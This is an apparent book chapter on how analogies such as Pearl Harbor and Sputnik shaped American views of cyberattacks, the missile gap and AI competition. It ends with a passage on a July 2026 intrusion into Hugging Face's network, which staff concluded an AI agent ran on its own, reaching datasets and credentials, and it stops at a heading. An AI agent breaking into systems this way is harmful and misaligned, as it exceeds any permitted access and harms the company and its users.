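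On the first day of an ambiguous attack, a national security adviser may know far more than any voter about the history of surprise attacks but almost as little about what has just happened. If knowledge of the present event is what protects people, he is least protected while he and his colleagues are deciding what kind of event it is. He can also recall more past cases than the voter can. None of the studies by Gilovich, Spellman and Holyoak, Ghilani and colleagues, or Blair and colleagues directly tested people who know a lot about past cases but little about the present one.

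Analogies could also influence officials through public opinion. Experiments with politicians, including members of the British parliament, indicate that public opinion affects what leaders are willing to do abroad. An analogy that persuaded nobody in the cabinet could therefore still make a policy easier to carry out or harder to abandon. The surveys give this idea only limited support. In the first, the comparisons with Munich and Cuba improved people's opinion of the president's strategy but made them no more likely to approve of him or want him re-elected.

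## The "cyber Pearl Harbor" in American debate

Truman and Kennedy each thought of a comparison after an event, but Americans who speak of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" are describing an attack that has not happened yet. Since 1991 they have compared the Japanese attack with a digital one in which an enemy cripples the country by surprise. In Khong's formula, A is Pearl Harbor and B is a predicted attack. When somebody does break into an important network, the comparison is already familiar, and people may simply ask whether this is the attack they were told to expect.

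### Three decades of warnings

Straub (2021), in *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor*, lists four people with some claim to the phrase. One is Winn Schwartau, a security consultant who wanted government and business computers to be better protected. He told a congressional committee in 1991 that their protection was so poor that an "electronic Pearl Harbor" was waiting to happen. Another is John Hamre, who became deputy secretary of defence in 1997.

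In the 1990s the phrase usually came with a request for money or organisation. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Says Its Computers Hit by Hackers* (1998) reports that the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts, had warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" the year before. The board wanted the Pentagon to sharply increase its spending on computer security, then about $1.6 billion a year.

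In June 1998, a statement from what is now the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee warned against waiting for "an electronic Pearl Harbor or Oklahoma City", where an American had bombed a federal building in 1995. It also quoted Peter Neumann, a computer security expert, who thought it might take "a Chernobyl-scale event" for people to take the danger seriously. The statement thus used a foreign attack, a domestic bombing and a reactor accident to argue for safer computers. The choice of event hardly matters for that purpose, but it would matter a great deal if the computers had already failed and people were using the comparison to work out why.

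On the anniversary of Pearl Harbor that December, Richard Clarke, then the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told a conference on defending infrastructure that an attack on information systems would be "much, much worse". One of his reasons, according to USIS Washington File's *Excerpts* (1998), was that the damage would be nationwide. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, a sceptical article published the same year in Issues in Science and Technology, complained that the menacing scenarios had remained "only scenarios". John Deutch, who ran the CIA in the mid-1990s, was more careful than most. He said he did not know whether an electronic Pearl Harbor would come, but was sure of "some very unpleasant circumstances", according to FCW (2016), a magazine on government technology.

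Leon Panetta made the best-known prediction in October 2012, as secretary of defence. He said that attacks on critical infrastructure, such as the power grid or the water supply, could be a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and deaths and "paralyze and shock the nation". He wanted stronger defences and urged Congress to pass a cybersecurity bill that had stalled in the Senate that summer.

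The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'* (2012) collected reactions to the speech. Stewart Baker, a former official at the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security, thought the concern was genuine, because a country that could spy well on computers could also damage them. He was judging adversaries by their capabilities, not their intentions. John Robb, a former Air Force pilot who writes about war, called the phrase "just a funding term". James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert at a Washington think tank, found it hard to imagine hackers killing many people, but easy to imagine a surprise for which the country was unprepared. A group he belonged to had once offered a pizza dinner for a better term, but nobody won, although one person suggested "Digital Dunkirk".

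Officials kept issuing such warnings. In 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said of cyber threats that "the lights are blinking red", according to CNAS's *Battlefield Internet* (2018). He was drawing on a different source case, the attacks of September 2001. Officials had used almost the same words about the months before those attacks. Panetta repeated his own warning in 2019.

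Twenty years of talk about a digital Pearl Harbor led to little effective preventive policy, according to John Arquilla, a professor of defence analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School. He reviews the record in a chapter of Perkovich and Levite's *Understanding Cyber Conflict* (2017), a collection of essays on historical analogies. Dozens of bills failed before Congress passed a 2015 act that encouraged companies to share information about incidents voluntarily. Opponents worried about privacy, and law enforcement agencies did not want products so secure that they could not get into them. Legislators can evidently accept that a danger is serious and still reject the trade-offs needed to address it.

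### Lawson and Middleton's study of the phrase

*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (Lawson and Middleton 2019) traces the analogy through American public debate from its first appearance in 1991 until just before Russia interfered in the 2016 election. The study combines content analysis, which sorts texts by what they contain, with rhetorical analysis, which examines how speakers try to persuade.

They found that government officials did most to spread the comparison and that news organisations repeated the officials' claims uncritically. Speakers were often vague about who would carry out the attack and offered little evidence that one was imminent. Throughout the 25 years, the phrase meant largely the same thing, a digital attack on critical infrastructure with catastrophic physical effects.

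In *Media, Fear and the Hyperreal*, Conway (2008) gives journalists a larger part, arguing that American media helped create the fear of cyberterrorism and did not merely transmit it. One of her examples is Arquilla's February 1998 story in *Wired* about a digital war in 2002. His characters blame a jihadist group, then China and Russia, then a shadowy figure in Afghanistan, before they discover a coalition of states that includes North Korea and Iraq. Conway finds the same uncertainty in serious journalism, where writers warned sometimes of hostile states, sometimes of terrorists, and sometimes of both. This fits Lawson and Middleton's finding that the attackers were vaguely defined. The fear did not depend on a particular enemy, so people could attach it to whichever one they had in mind.

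Straub doubts that the meaning was so stable. He cites writers who use the phrase to mean complacency, an undefended system, or a cyberattack that accompanies an invasion. Descriptions of real incidents support him. In The Washington Times (2011), Lewis calls the 2007 theft of data from the Pentagon an "espionage Pearl Harbor". FCW describes the 2015 breach at the federal Office of Personnel Management, in which intruders copied millions of personal records and destroyed nothing, as having "near-Pearl Harbor proportions". The two findings are compatible if speakers mean destruction when they predict a cyber Pearl Harbor but also apply the phrase to large thefts that have already happened.

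Lawson and Middleton also argue that the phrase did harm. In an article for C4ISRNET, a military technology site, they write that constant worry about doomsday kept Americans from seeing the threats they actually faced, including the Russian operations of 2016. They quote Lewis, who used another Second World War analogy when he said that by concentrating on infrastructure the country had built "a cyber Maginot Line that our opponents easily move around".

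A study of texts cannot show that an agency paid less attention to election interference because its staff had 1941 in mind. Showing this would require process tracing through budgets, orders to intelligence collectors and internal briefings. Lawson and Middleton say that officials also used the Pearl Harbor comparison in internal discussions, which would bring it closer to decisions. But that doesn't show that officials would have noticed what Russia was doing if they hadn't used the comparison.

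There is some evidence against the claim. Before the Russian operations, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that a "cyber Armageddon" was not the real danger, yet Russia still caught the country unprepared. People also had good reasons, apart from the Pearl Harbor analogy, to worry about infrastructure. In December 2015 hackers got into the control systems of several Ukrainian electricity companies and disconnected thirty substations. And if Arquilla is right that the phrase produced little policy, it is harder to blame it for misdirecting policy, although it may still have taken up attention.

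### What people expected and what Russia did

*Unpacking cyberterrorism discourse* quotes a definition of a "digital Pearl Harbour" as a "full-scale digital assault" on telephone networks, power grids or air traffic control, with widespread destruction and possibly deaths. People who extend the analogy to other features of the 1941 attack also expect a foreign state to have planned the assault, to strike by surprise, and to do most of the harm in one blow. They expect the damage to be visible to everyone and the victim to respond with military force.

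Straub proposes separating three parts of the comparison: the attacker's goal, the event, and its effect on the victim. Japan hoped to weaken the American will to fight, its aircraft surprised the fleet, and the attack united Americans behind the war. A digital attack might resemble Pearl Harbor in only one of these respects, and a speaker who specified which one would be making a much narrower claim.

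In 2016 Russian intelligence officers stole emails from Democratic Party organisations and campaign staff and arranged their publication, while a Russian company ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. As at Pearl Harbor, a foreign state surprised the American government. But the operations went on for months and broke no machinery, and nobody has been able to measure how many votes they changed. President Obama responded by expelling diplomats and imposing sanctions.

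Senator Mark Warner, then vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, drew a different comparison between these operations and Pearl Harbor. In a foreword based on remarks he made on the anniversary of the attack, he called both intelligence failures and described the later one as "a failure of imagination". Lawson and Middleton think the Pearl Harbor analogy caused the oversight that Warner was using it to criticise.

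In December 2020 investigators discovered that Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in software made by SolarWinds. Customers who installed the software gave the Russians access to their networks. The victims included private companies, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Within days one website announced that the United States had been hit by a "Cyber-Pearl Harbor", and Senator Richard Durbin called the intrusion "virtually a declaration of war".

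Lawson and Brandon Valeriano, a political scientist at the Marine Corps University, objected the same week in *The Russian 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' That Wasn't* (2020). They argued that the Russians had been spying, as great powers regularly do on each other, and that stealing information is not an act of war. They thought the label dangerous because it distorts people's view of what happened and how a government might respond. A country is expected to fight after a Pearl Harbor, but when it finds spies in its networks, it removes them, repairs its defences and perhaps expels some diplomats.

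Lawson and Valeriano reached this judgement quickly, while acknowledging that nobody yet knew how far the operation went. Spies and saboteurs need much the same access, so in that first week no one outside the Russian government could be sure the intruders would only read files. But Lawson and Valeriano had better grounds than the people they were criticising, who compared SolarWinds with a single air raid. They compared it with many earlier intrusions by states, most of which had been espionage. Investigators' later findings support the view that SolarWinds was espionage too.

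Sidney Powell, a lawyer who had worked for President Trump, also used the phrase that month, for an attack that had not happened. She claimed that Venezuela, China and other countries had rigged voting machines in the presidential election, and called this a "cyber Pearl Harbor", which implied both a foreign enemy and a national emergency. Officials found no such interference. The *Maine* did explode, whereas Powell had no evidence that the attack she described took place.

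Lawson and Valeriano are less convincing when they argue that the Americans missed the SolarWinds operation because they were preoccupied with the danger of a major hack during the 2020 election. The journalist Jim Geraghty similarly thought that attention to Russian disinformation had distracted people from the theft of the personnel records. So according to these critics, the United States missed the disinformation of 2016 because it was watching the power grid, and missed the espionage of 2020 because it was watching for disinformation and attacks on the election. Governments always watch some threats more closely than others, so after any surprise a critic can say they watched the wrong ones. Such explanations need evidence that people and money would otherwise have gone to the threat that was missed.

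### The case for the comparison

Emily Goldman and Michael Warner, who worked for US Cyber Command, defend the analogy in Perkovich and Levite's collection by correcting the history behind it. They argue that the attack on Pearl Harbor was not a complete surprise. The United States had cut off trade with Japan to stop its expansion, and officials in Washington expected war, though not an imminent raid on Hawaii. The Japanese admirals wanted to keep the US fleet from interfering while Japan seized oil and islands, not to conquer the United States. They hoped the Americans would then accept the result.

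On this account, the lesson is about when an enemy might attack and what it would target. To gain time, a weaker state that feels cornered may attack a stronger state's ability to move its forces. James Wirtz makes a similar argument in an earlier collection from the Naval Postgraduate School. Straub quotes Wirtz's prediction that a weaker opponent would combine a cyberattack with conventional operations to present the United States with a "fait accompli".

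Goldman and Warner therefore worry less about blackouts in American cities than about military supplies. Their main example is US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world. It conducts 90 per cent of its transactions on unclassified networks, because the companies it depends on cannot use the Pentagon's secure one. Senate investigators found that hackers sponsored by the Chinese government had broken into military contractors' systems at least twenty times in a single year. Goldman and Warner add that Japan would have done better to bomb the fuel tanks and dockyards at Pearl Harbor than the old battleships.

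This is a much better analogy than the one with burning ships and a helpless nation. In Khong's formula, X is a confrontation in which a weaker state sees a chance to paralyse a stronger one's forces, and Y is a surprise attack for that purpose. Goldman and Warner can explain why X would lead to Y, and they therefore advise taking signs of reconnaissance seriously, protecting the supply networks and learning to keep working after an intruder gets in.

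They are weaker on how likely such an attack is. They answer sceptics by saying that an air raid on Pearl Harbor also seemed improbable before it happened. It did, but many improbable attacks never happen, so one that did happen doesn't show how likely another is.

They also use the comparison to raise the possibility of striking first. They write that if Americans had seen six Japanese aircraft carriers speeding towards Hawaii on 6 December 1941, the Army might lawfully have bombed the ships, but that few clear guidelines exist for pre-emptive strikes against cyberattacks. The comparison is least reliable here, because carriers on that course could hardly have had a peaceful purpose. An intruder in a military network may be preparing an attack, collecting intelligence or showing off to friends, and may use the same tools for all three purposes.

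Arquilla prefers another episode of the same war. In 2012 he had called Pearl Harbor the wrong metaphor because "there is no 'Battleship Row' in cyberspace", meaning no single place where one blow could do as much damage. In his later chapter he accepts that the comparison has been useful to the military but proposes adding a second one, the "harbor lights". For three months in early 1942, American coastal cities refused to dim their lights, and German submarines sank ships passing in front of the lights. Local businesses feared losing money, and Miami's chamber of commerce said a dim-out would ruin the tourist season. After the government imposed blackouts and the Navy began to escort ships in convoys, submarine attacks in American waters fell from 98 in March and April to 26 in July and August.

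In Arquilla's comparison, the lit harbours stand for unencrypted data, and the blackouts and convoys stand for encryption. This fits most cyber incidents better than Pearl Harbor does, because the losses come one at a time over months and the victims could prevent many of them. It also draws attention to what companies and governments have failed to do to protect themselves. Arquilla points out that the comparison fails in one respect, because the German submarines moved on to easier targets once the coast was defended, but thieves who want the designs of a leading American firm cannot find them anywhere else.

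### Solar Sunrise

During the Solar Sunrise intrusions of February 1998, American officials thought a hostile state might be attacking their military networks. The United States was preparing for air strikes on Iraq, which had barred United Nations weapons inspectors from several sites, and was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. On 3 February an Air Force computer team told the FBI that intruders were getting into government systems. Freeh (1998), then director of the FBI, wrote in the memorandum *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC* that they were using a flaw specialists had seen hackers exploit for about a year. The intruders broke into at least 11 defence systems, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

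Officials suspected Iraq because of the timing, the targets and the route. The intruders had entered systems that the armed forces used for logistics, administration and accounting, and would need in a war. They had also passed through Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. But the route alone did not show that Iraq was responsible, because hackers commonly go through other people's computers to hide where they are. These intruders had also been in systems at Harvard and Notre Dame.

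Nothing in the surviving documents suggests that officials reasoned from Pearl Harbor. The FBI's *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), a memorandum sent to all field offices on 18 February, attributes the Pentagon's concern to the "scale and timing" of the intrusions during preparations for military operations. It mentions no earlier event, and neither does Freeh's account of the case. Pearl Harbor appears in the papers that the National Security Archive describes, but as the name of a naval station on the list of targets. When Hamre briefed the press on 25 February, it was the reporters who added the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" to their article, taking it from the Defense Science Board's warning. Hamre's testimony to Congress a year later, *Statement of The Honorable John J. Hamre*, does not make the comparison either, although Straub names him among the people who made the phrase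 known.

The papers are few and partly blacked out, and someone may have made the comparison in conversation. But on this evidence, officials suspected an Iraqi attack because they were about to fight Iraq. They were reasoning from direct knowledge of a current opponent, as the analysts at Tonkin had.

A recent exercise, Eligible Receiver in 1997, may also have made them readier to suspect an attack by a hostile state. NSA staff played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban attackers and showed how badly the Pentagon detected intrusions. Hamre testified that Solar Sunrise confirmed the exercise's findings, but he does not say that the exercise influenced whom people suspected.

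Hamre recalled that the international situation greatly increased the pressure for a quick response. He and his colleagues still considered that the intruders might be amateurs, who tried to get into Pentagon computers every day. Congressional researchers put the number of attempts at 250,000 a year. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes him as saying that after about a week "we became convinced that it was probably hackers", though the overseas connections left some doubt. At the briefing on 25 February, he told reporters that the intrusions had "all the appearances of a game" and that most of the activity seemed to be centred in the United States, but he would not rule out Iraq.

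Investigators used a court-ordered wiretap to establish who was responsible. On the day of Hamre's briefing, agents searched the homes of two boys in California, who confessed in front of their parents. One of the boys, asked why he had done it, said, "It's the power, dude." The boys also told agents about an older teenager in Israel, Ehud Tenenbaum.

Luck also helped. The intruders had reached only unclassified systems and hurt nobody, so the government could take three weeks to investigate. Two of the three intruders lived where an American court could authorise a wiretap. On 23 February Kofi Annan, the United Nations secretary-general, reached an agreement with Iraq on inspections that averted the air strikes. If the bombing had begun and supplies had then failed to arrive, officials would have had the same ambiguous evidence and far less time. The FBI and Pentagon papers contain no proposal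 to retaliate against Iraq for the intrusions, so the government may never have been close to a wrong response.

The Pentagon could start defending itself without knowing who the intruders were, because the measures it took would have been as useful against Iraq as against three teenagers. It put staff on 24-hour shifts during the intrusions, later installed detection systems on important parts of its networks, and in December 1998 set up a joint task force to defend them.

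## How "Sputnik moments" turn technical news into a race

Unlike the intrusions of 1998, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 left no doubt about who was responsible. But Americans disagreed about whether it was a stunt, proof that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in technology, or a sign that Soviet missiles would soon outnumber American ones. President Eisenhower thought it was close to a stunt. Many politicians and journalists favored the other two interpretations, which determined much of what the government did next.

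### Eisenhower's view and the public alarm

Six days after Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower met his senior officials. According to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957), Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said the launch was not a surprise, because his analysts had estimated a year earlier that the Soviets could orbit a satellite at any time after November 1957. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defence, saw a benefit, because the Americans wanted other countries to accept that satellites could pass over their territory, and Sputnik had crossed nearly all of them without a protest. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, worried that American scientists would be drawn into a race to do everything before the Russians. Eisenhower told everyone to say that the government had a good plan and would stick to it.

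He had taken the same position in public the day before. According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, he told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air". Time's *Defense The Race to Come* quotes him as saying that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He had an obvious political reason to play down the satellite, but the minutes suggest that he meant what he said.

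His officials were less calm. Quarles acknowledged that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the Americans had believed. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, called the first reactions abroad "pretty somber". Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information agency, wondered whether the United States should plan to win the next contest, perhaps by reaching the moon, though he added that he was not sure he believed his own suggestion.

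There is good evidence that the alarm came from how people interpreted the satellite and not from any new military danger. Barnhart (2022), in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition*, notes that 38 days before Sputnik, the Soviets had announced that they could fire long-range missiles at any part of the world. That was the news that mattered for American security, but the international press took little notice. Sputnik carried only a simple radio transmitter, but people could hear it on their own radios and look for it through binoculars.

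According to NASA's account, the furor over Sputnik took several days to build, while opinion-makers worked out what the launch meant for national security. NASA's *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* describes a "Pearl Harbor" effect on the public and an illusion of a technological gap. Surveys from that October fit the illusion of a gap better than the "Pearl Harbor" effect. Barnhart cites the political analyst Samuel Lubell, who found no panic at all. Barnhart also cites a Gallup poll in which only half of respondents were surprised that the Soviets had been first and 61 per cent expected satellites to serve good purposes. Historians now largely think the hysteria was confined to the elite.

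Some of that elite found it politically useful. George Reedy, an aide to Senator Lyndon Johnson, wrote that the issue, properly handled, would "blast the Republicans out of the water." Johnson held weeks of public hearings on American preparedness. Charles Wilson, who had just left office as Eisenhower's defence secretary, compared the Democrats' reaction to that of heavy drinkers who hear a cork pop.

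Eisenhower's critics were right that Sputnik damaged America's reputation abroad, though a satellite can be poor evidence of which country has the better scientists. In a 1960 survey by the US Information Agency, 59 per cent of French respondents expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science within ten years, and 18 per cent expected the United States to.

### What the government bought

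Eisenhower asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for defence to speed up existing missile programmes. By his own account, two-thirds of it was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need for acceleration." He was therefore requesting nearly $900 million mainly in response to an interpretation of Sputnik that he rejected, so his budget request was misleading evidence of what he believed.

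The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958, and the agency spent its first months managing rocket programmes, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise*. Eisenhower at first wanted the military to run the whole space programme, to avoid spending money on glamorous projects of no use to national security. He gave way, and in July Congress authorised a separate civilian agency, NASA. Barnhart reports that both Eisenhower and NASA's first administrator later said the agency was based on "psychological values".

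Congress also passed the National Defense Education Act, a seven-year, $1 billion programme of loans and grants for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. ProQuest, in its guide to that Congress, calls it the largest commitment to education the federal government had ever made. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, suggested after the launch that promoting an education bill as a defence measure would improve its chances. Sputnik therefore helps to explain the bill's passage more clearly than its authors' reasons for wanting it.

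Shanahan (2014) argues that Eisenhower's space policy continued a strategy he already had, rather than reacting to Sputnik. This is persuasive for the reconnaissance satellites, which the CIA was developing before the launch. It is harder to reconcile with Eisenhower's remark about the $1.3 billion, or with his decision to put the huge Saturn rocket on a crash schedule because he thought nothing else would have a "major psychological effect".

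### A race for prestige

Barnhart uses these decisions to distinguish two kinds of international race. In a race for security, a government builds whatever best protects it against its rival's new weapons, and can do so in secret. In a race for prestige, it tries to change what people believe about who leads. By Barnhart's definition, a country has prestige if everyone thinks that everyone thinks it has some admired quality. Achievements that are secret or that only specialists understand therefore do not bring prestige.

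The theory predicts that the leading country will at first be reluctant to compete, since it gains little from change. It will join the race when a rival close to it in rank does something spectacular in a field on which the leader's reputation depends. By then it will feel that its position is in danger, so it will overspend on the most visible projects it can find.

Kennedy's choices as president fit this pattern closely. By 1960 the United States was ahead in the number and sophistication of its satellites, but few people abroad had noticed. Kennedy complained to his advisers that everybody told him a $125 million instrument at Stanford was the best in the world, but he could not remember that it was a particle accelerator. He said he would have preferred a more useful triumph, such as taking the salt out of seawater, if it had been as dramatic as space. In 1962 he told the heads of NASA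 and the National Science Foundation that everything should be tied to reaching the moon before the Russians, and that otherwise the money was not worth spending, because "I am not that interested in space." At its height, the Apollo moon programme took more than 4 per cent of the federal budget.

Prestige only partly explains what happened in 1957 and 1958, because the rocket that carried Sputnik could also carry a warhead. Barnhart accepts that prestige and security motives often occur together. The case for prestige is strongest for Apollo, because the moon was of no use in defending the United States.

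### The missile gap

The satellite also affected how American intelligence officers counted Soviet weapons. The "missile gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The table compares American estimates with a later count.

| Date and source | What it describes | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
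| December 1957, intelligence agencies | Possible by mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| February 1960, intelligence agencies | Probable by mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| September 1961, intelligence agencies | In place at the time | 10–25 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | In place in mid-1961 | About 50 |
| Later research | In place at the end of 1960 | 2 |

Most of these estimates come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which includes a 1968 talking paper on how the agencies went wrong. It concludes that the scare was caused by the surge of Soviet missile tests and space flights from the summer of 1957, which influenced analysts, politicians and the public, and that the estimates only contributed to it.

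The analysts' reasoning had the same form as a historical analogy. The Soviets had built a powerful and reliable rocket, and the analysts expected a country that valued such a weapon to produce it in quantity. But the rocket was too cumbersome to deploy on a large scale, and around 1958 the Soviet leaders apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better design. According to NASA historians, four were ever deployed as ICBMs. The test flights showed that the rocket worked, but revealed little about how awkward it would be to maintain at dozens of bases.

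Some officials had reached nearly the right answer long before September 1961. According to an NSA recollection published by the Department of Defense, an intelligence group reported in April 1960 that it could identify only one operational ICBM site in the Soviet Union, the test range at Tyuratam. The group's chairman briefed Allen Dulles, who set up a permanent working group to examine every suspected site. But the estimate for mid-1961 hardly changed before the November 1960 presidential election. The analysts had decided that a lack of evidence for missiles could not show that there were none. This was reasonable while they could not see most of the country, but it meant that only a wide search could lower the estimate.

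Kennedy used the higher figures in his campaign. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviets had made "the great breakthrough in space and in missiles" and would be ahead in the early 1960s. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* finds that he consistently misdescribed the trend, but also that intelligence officials had given him estimates they later reduced. It adds that people were comparing the number of missiles the Pentagon planned to build with a Soviet figure that was, for most of the period, a guess at what the country could build. The United States never had fewer ICBMs deployed than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap.

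Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. He boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced the highest estimates. So the Soviet Union, the Air Force and the opposition party all stood to gain from the same exaggeration, and the few people who knew better could not publish the evidence.

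Popular accounts are mostly right to credit spy satellites with ending the missile gap. The first successful CORONA satellite mission, in August 1960, narrowed the uncertainty. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, argues that definitive proof came from another mission late in 1961. An official history, CIA (1975), gives joint credit to photographs, intercepted communications and clandestine sources. The September 1961 estimate, published as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), reports that analysts had positively identified three ICBM complexes in the previous three months, all still under construction. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, partly because he thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. That policy may instead have been a bluff to conceal the lack of one.

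In a conversation that Kennedy secretly recorded, McNamara later called the missile gap a myth that had done great harm. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* reproduces the conversation.

### How a race analogy differs from an attack analogy

A comparison with Sputnik requires only a rival who is ahead, whereas one with Pearl Harbor requires an enemy who has done harm. The rival need not have broken any law or hurt anyone, and usually announces the achievement. The hard question is how far ahead the rival is, and by what measure, rather than who did it, as after an attack.

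The two comparisons therefore lead to different errors. A government that wrongly concludes it was attacked may strike an innocent country, which it cannot undo. If it wrongly concludes that a rival is ahead, it spends money and hurries, though some of the spending may still produce something useful. And because the rival often wants to look strong, a suspicious official who would never believe its denial of an attack may believe its boast about a missile.

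The distinction can break down when the race is for weapons, as it did when falling behind in ICBMs became a reason for Americans to fear a surprise attack. American analysts concluded that a lead in ICBMs would give the Soviets their best chance of military advantage in mid-1961, because American bombers and missiles would still be poorly protected then.

### Later Sputnik moments

President Barack Obama told Congress in January 2011 that "this is our generation's Sputnik moment." He pointed to China's solar research and its supercomputer, then the fastest in the world, and asked for more spending on biomedical research, information technology and clean energy. Congress did little of what he asked. It did not adopt his target of getting 80 per cent of electricity from clean sources by 2035, and that August it passed a law capping federal spending. It had renewed its main science funding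 programme, but Obama signed that bill three weeks before the speech. Nor had any single Chinese achievement alarmed the public as Sputnik had, and Barnhart's theory suggests that a list of trends is a poor substitute for such an event.

In October 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that a Chinese test of a hypersonic weapon that summer was "very close" to a Sputnik moment. The vehicle had reportedly travelled around the world before gliding towards its target. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft, so people disagreed about what the event was as well as what it meant. The Pentagon's request for hypersonic research rose from $3.8 billion for 2022 to $4.7 billion for 2023. But the 2022 request was also an increase, and officials had submitted it before the test. Milley's remark may have made the next increase easier to defend, but the programme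 was already under way.

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese business, applied the comparison to China in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He argued that the country had its Sputnik moment when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the best players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017. This is a better match than Obama's, since the contests were dramatic, easy to follow and in a game the Chinese regard as their own. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry that Barnhart puts at $150 billion. The timing is only weak evidence that Ke Jie's defeat prompted the plan, because Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and a national plan of that size must have been in preparation well before he played. The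 earlier match, in March 2016, could have influenced both documents, but establishing that would require seeing the drafts.

Americans were looking for a Sputnik moment in AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, said in 2017 that it had arrived. In 2022, Barnhart thought it had not, because China had done nothing in AI that ordinary people could see and understand as a defeat for the United States.

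On 26 January 2025 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1, a model released six days earlier by the Chinese company DeepSeek, "AI's Sputnik moment". R1 performed about as well on many tests as a model OpenAI had released in the preceding months, and DeepSeek reported a strikingly low cost for training the model it was built on. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors were reacting to the fear that AI companies would need fewer chips, rather than to a call for more spending.

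President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call, and in July his administration published an AI strategy titled "Winning the Race". He had ordered that strategy on 23 January, three days before Andreessen's post, and had announced a $500 billion private data-centre project on 21 January. The analogy may have strengthened the case for policies already under way, and it gave their supporters a convenient phrase. Andreessen's firm also invested in American AI companies, which stood to benefit if the government wanted to move quickly.

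### Useful investment or a false deficit

The best argument for the comparison is that it gets governments to pay for things they neglect. Schools, basic research and satellites all had advocates before October 1957, and Sputnik gave them a majority. ARPA later funded the computer network that grew into the internet. The language teaching that followed Sputnik was worth having even though the missile gap was imaginary.

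Later cases make it doubtful that the Sputnik comparison can raise money for science by itself. In 1958 Congress was reacting to a satellite launched by a nuclear-armed enemy, and an election was approaching. Obama had little more than the phrase "Sputnik moment." Money raised this way also goes to projects that look like victories. Kennedy pressed NASA to put the moon landing ahead of weather satellites and other scientific work, which a government that only wanted more science would not have done.

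Haste is the more serious consequence. In December 1957 Eisenhower's officials pressed ahead with the first American satellite launch, on a Vanguard rocket, even though scientists had warned of possible technical problems. Barnhart says the White House would not tolerate another delay. The rocket exploded two seconds after liftoff. Nobody was aboard, so the haste led only to embarrassment and the loss of a rocket.

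*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can raise the risk, because developers who feel safer release immature systems sooner. The danger is particularly great between closely matched competitors. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from observing AI companies. If it holds outside the model, a mistaken belief that a rival is close could produce some of the same danger as a rival who really is. Hatz also finds broad agreement among scholars that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, since AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. A country can lead in one part of AI and trail in another, and photographs can't settle who is ahead as they did with Soviet missile sites.

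### When the failure is one's own

The explosion of the American Vanguard rocket in Florida was an accident, and the Soviets had nothing to do with it. Engineers needed to know what had gone wrong in the first two seconds. But the press treated the explosion mainly as another defeat in the space race and nicknamed the rocket "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik", while Khrushchev offered the United States technical help under a programme for underdeveloped nations.

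A serious AI incident could be read in the same way. Suppose a system built and operated by an American company disables part of a power grid, and nobody yet knows whether the cause was a design fault, a careless operator or an intruder. None of this concerns China's progress in AI, but an official who already thinks of AI as a race may still ask first whether the incident will let China get ahead, and then count each week that the company's systems stay off as a week lost to a rival. If he treats the race as more urgent than finding the cause, investigators may lose the time they need, even if he accepts that there was a fault and blames nobody abroad for it.

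## Comparisons made after the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI systems built by one American company broke into the computers of another. A presidential adviser treated the breach as a matter of competition with China before the public knew who had built the AI systems.

Over the weekend of 11 July, an intruder moved through part of the internal network of Hugging Face, a New York company whose website hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. After studying a log of more than 17,000 events, the staff concluded that an AI agent had run the whole operation. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. The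 company reported the breach to law enforcement.

### Five days without a culprit

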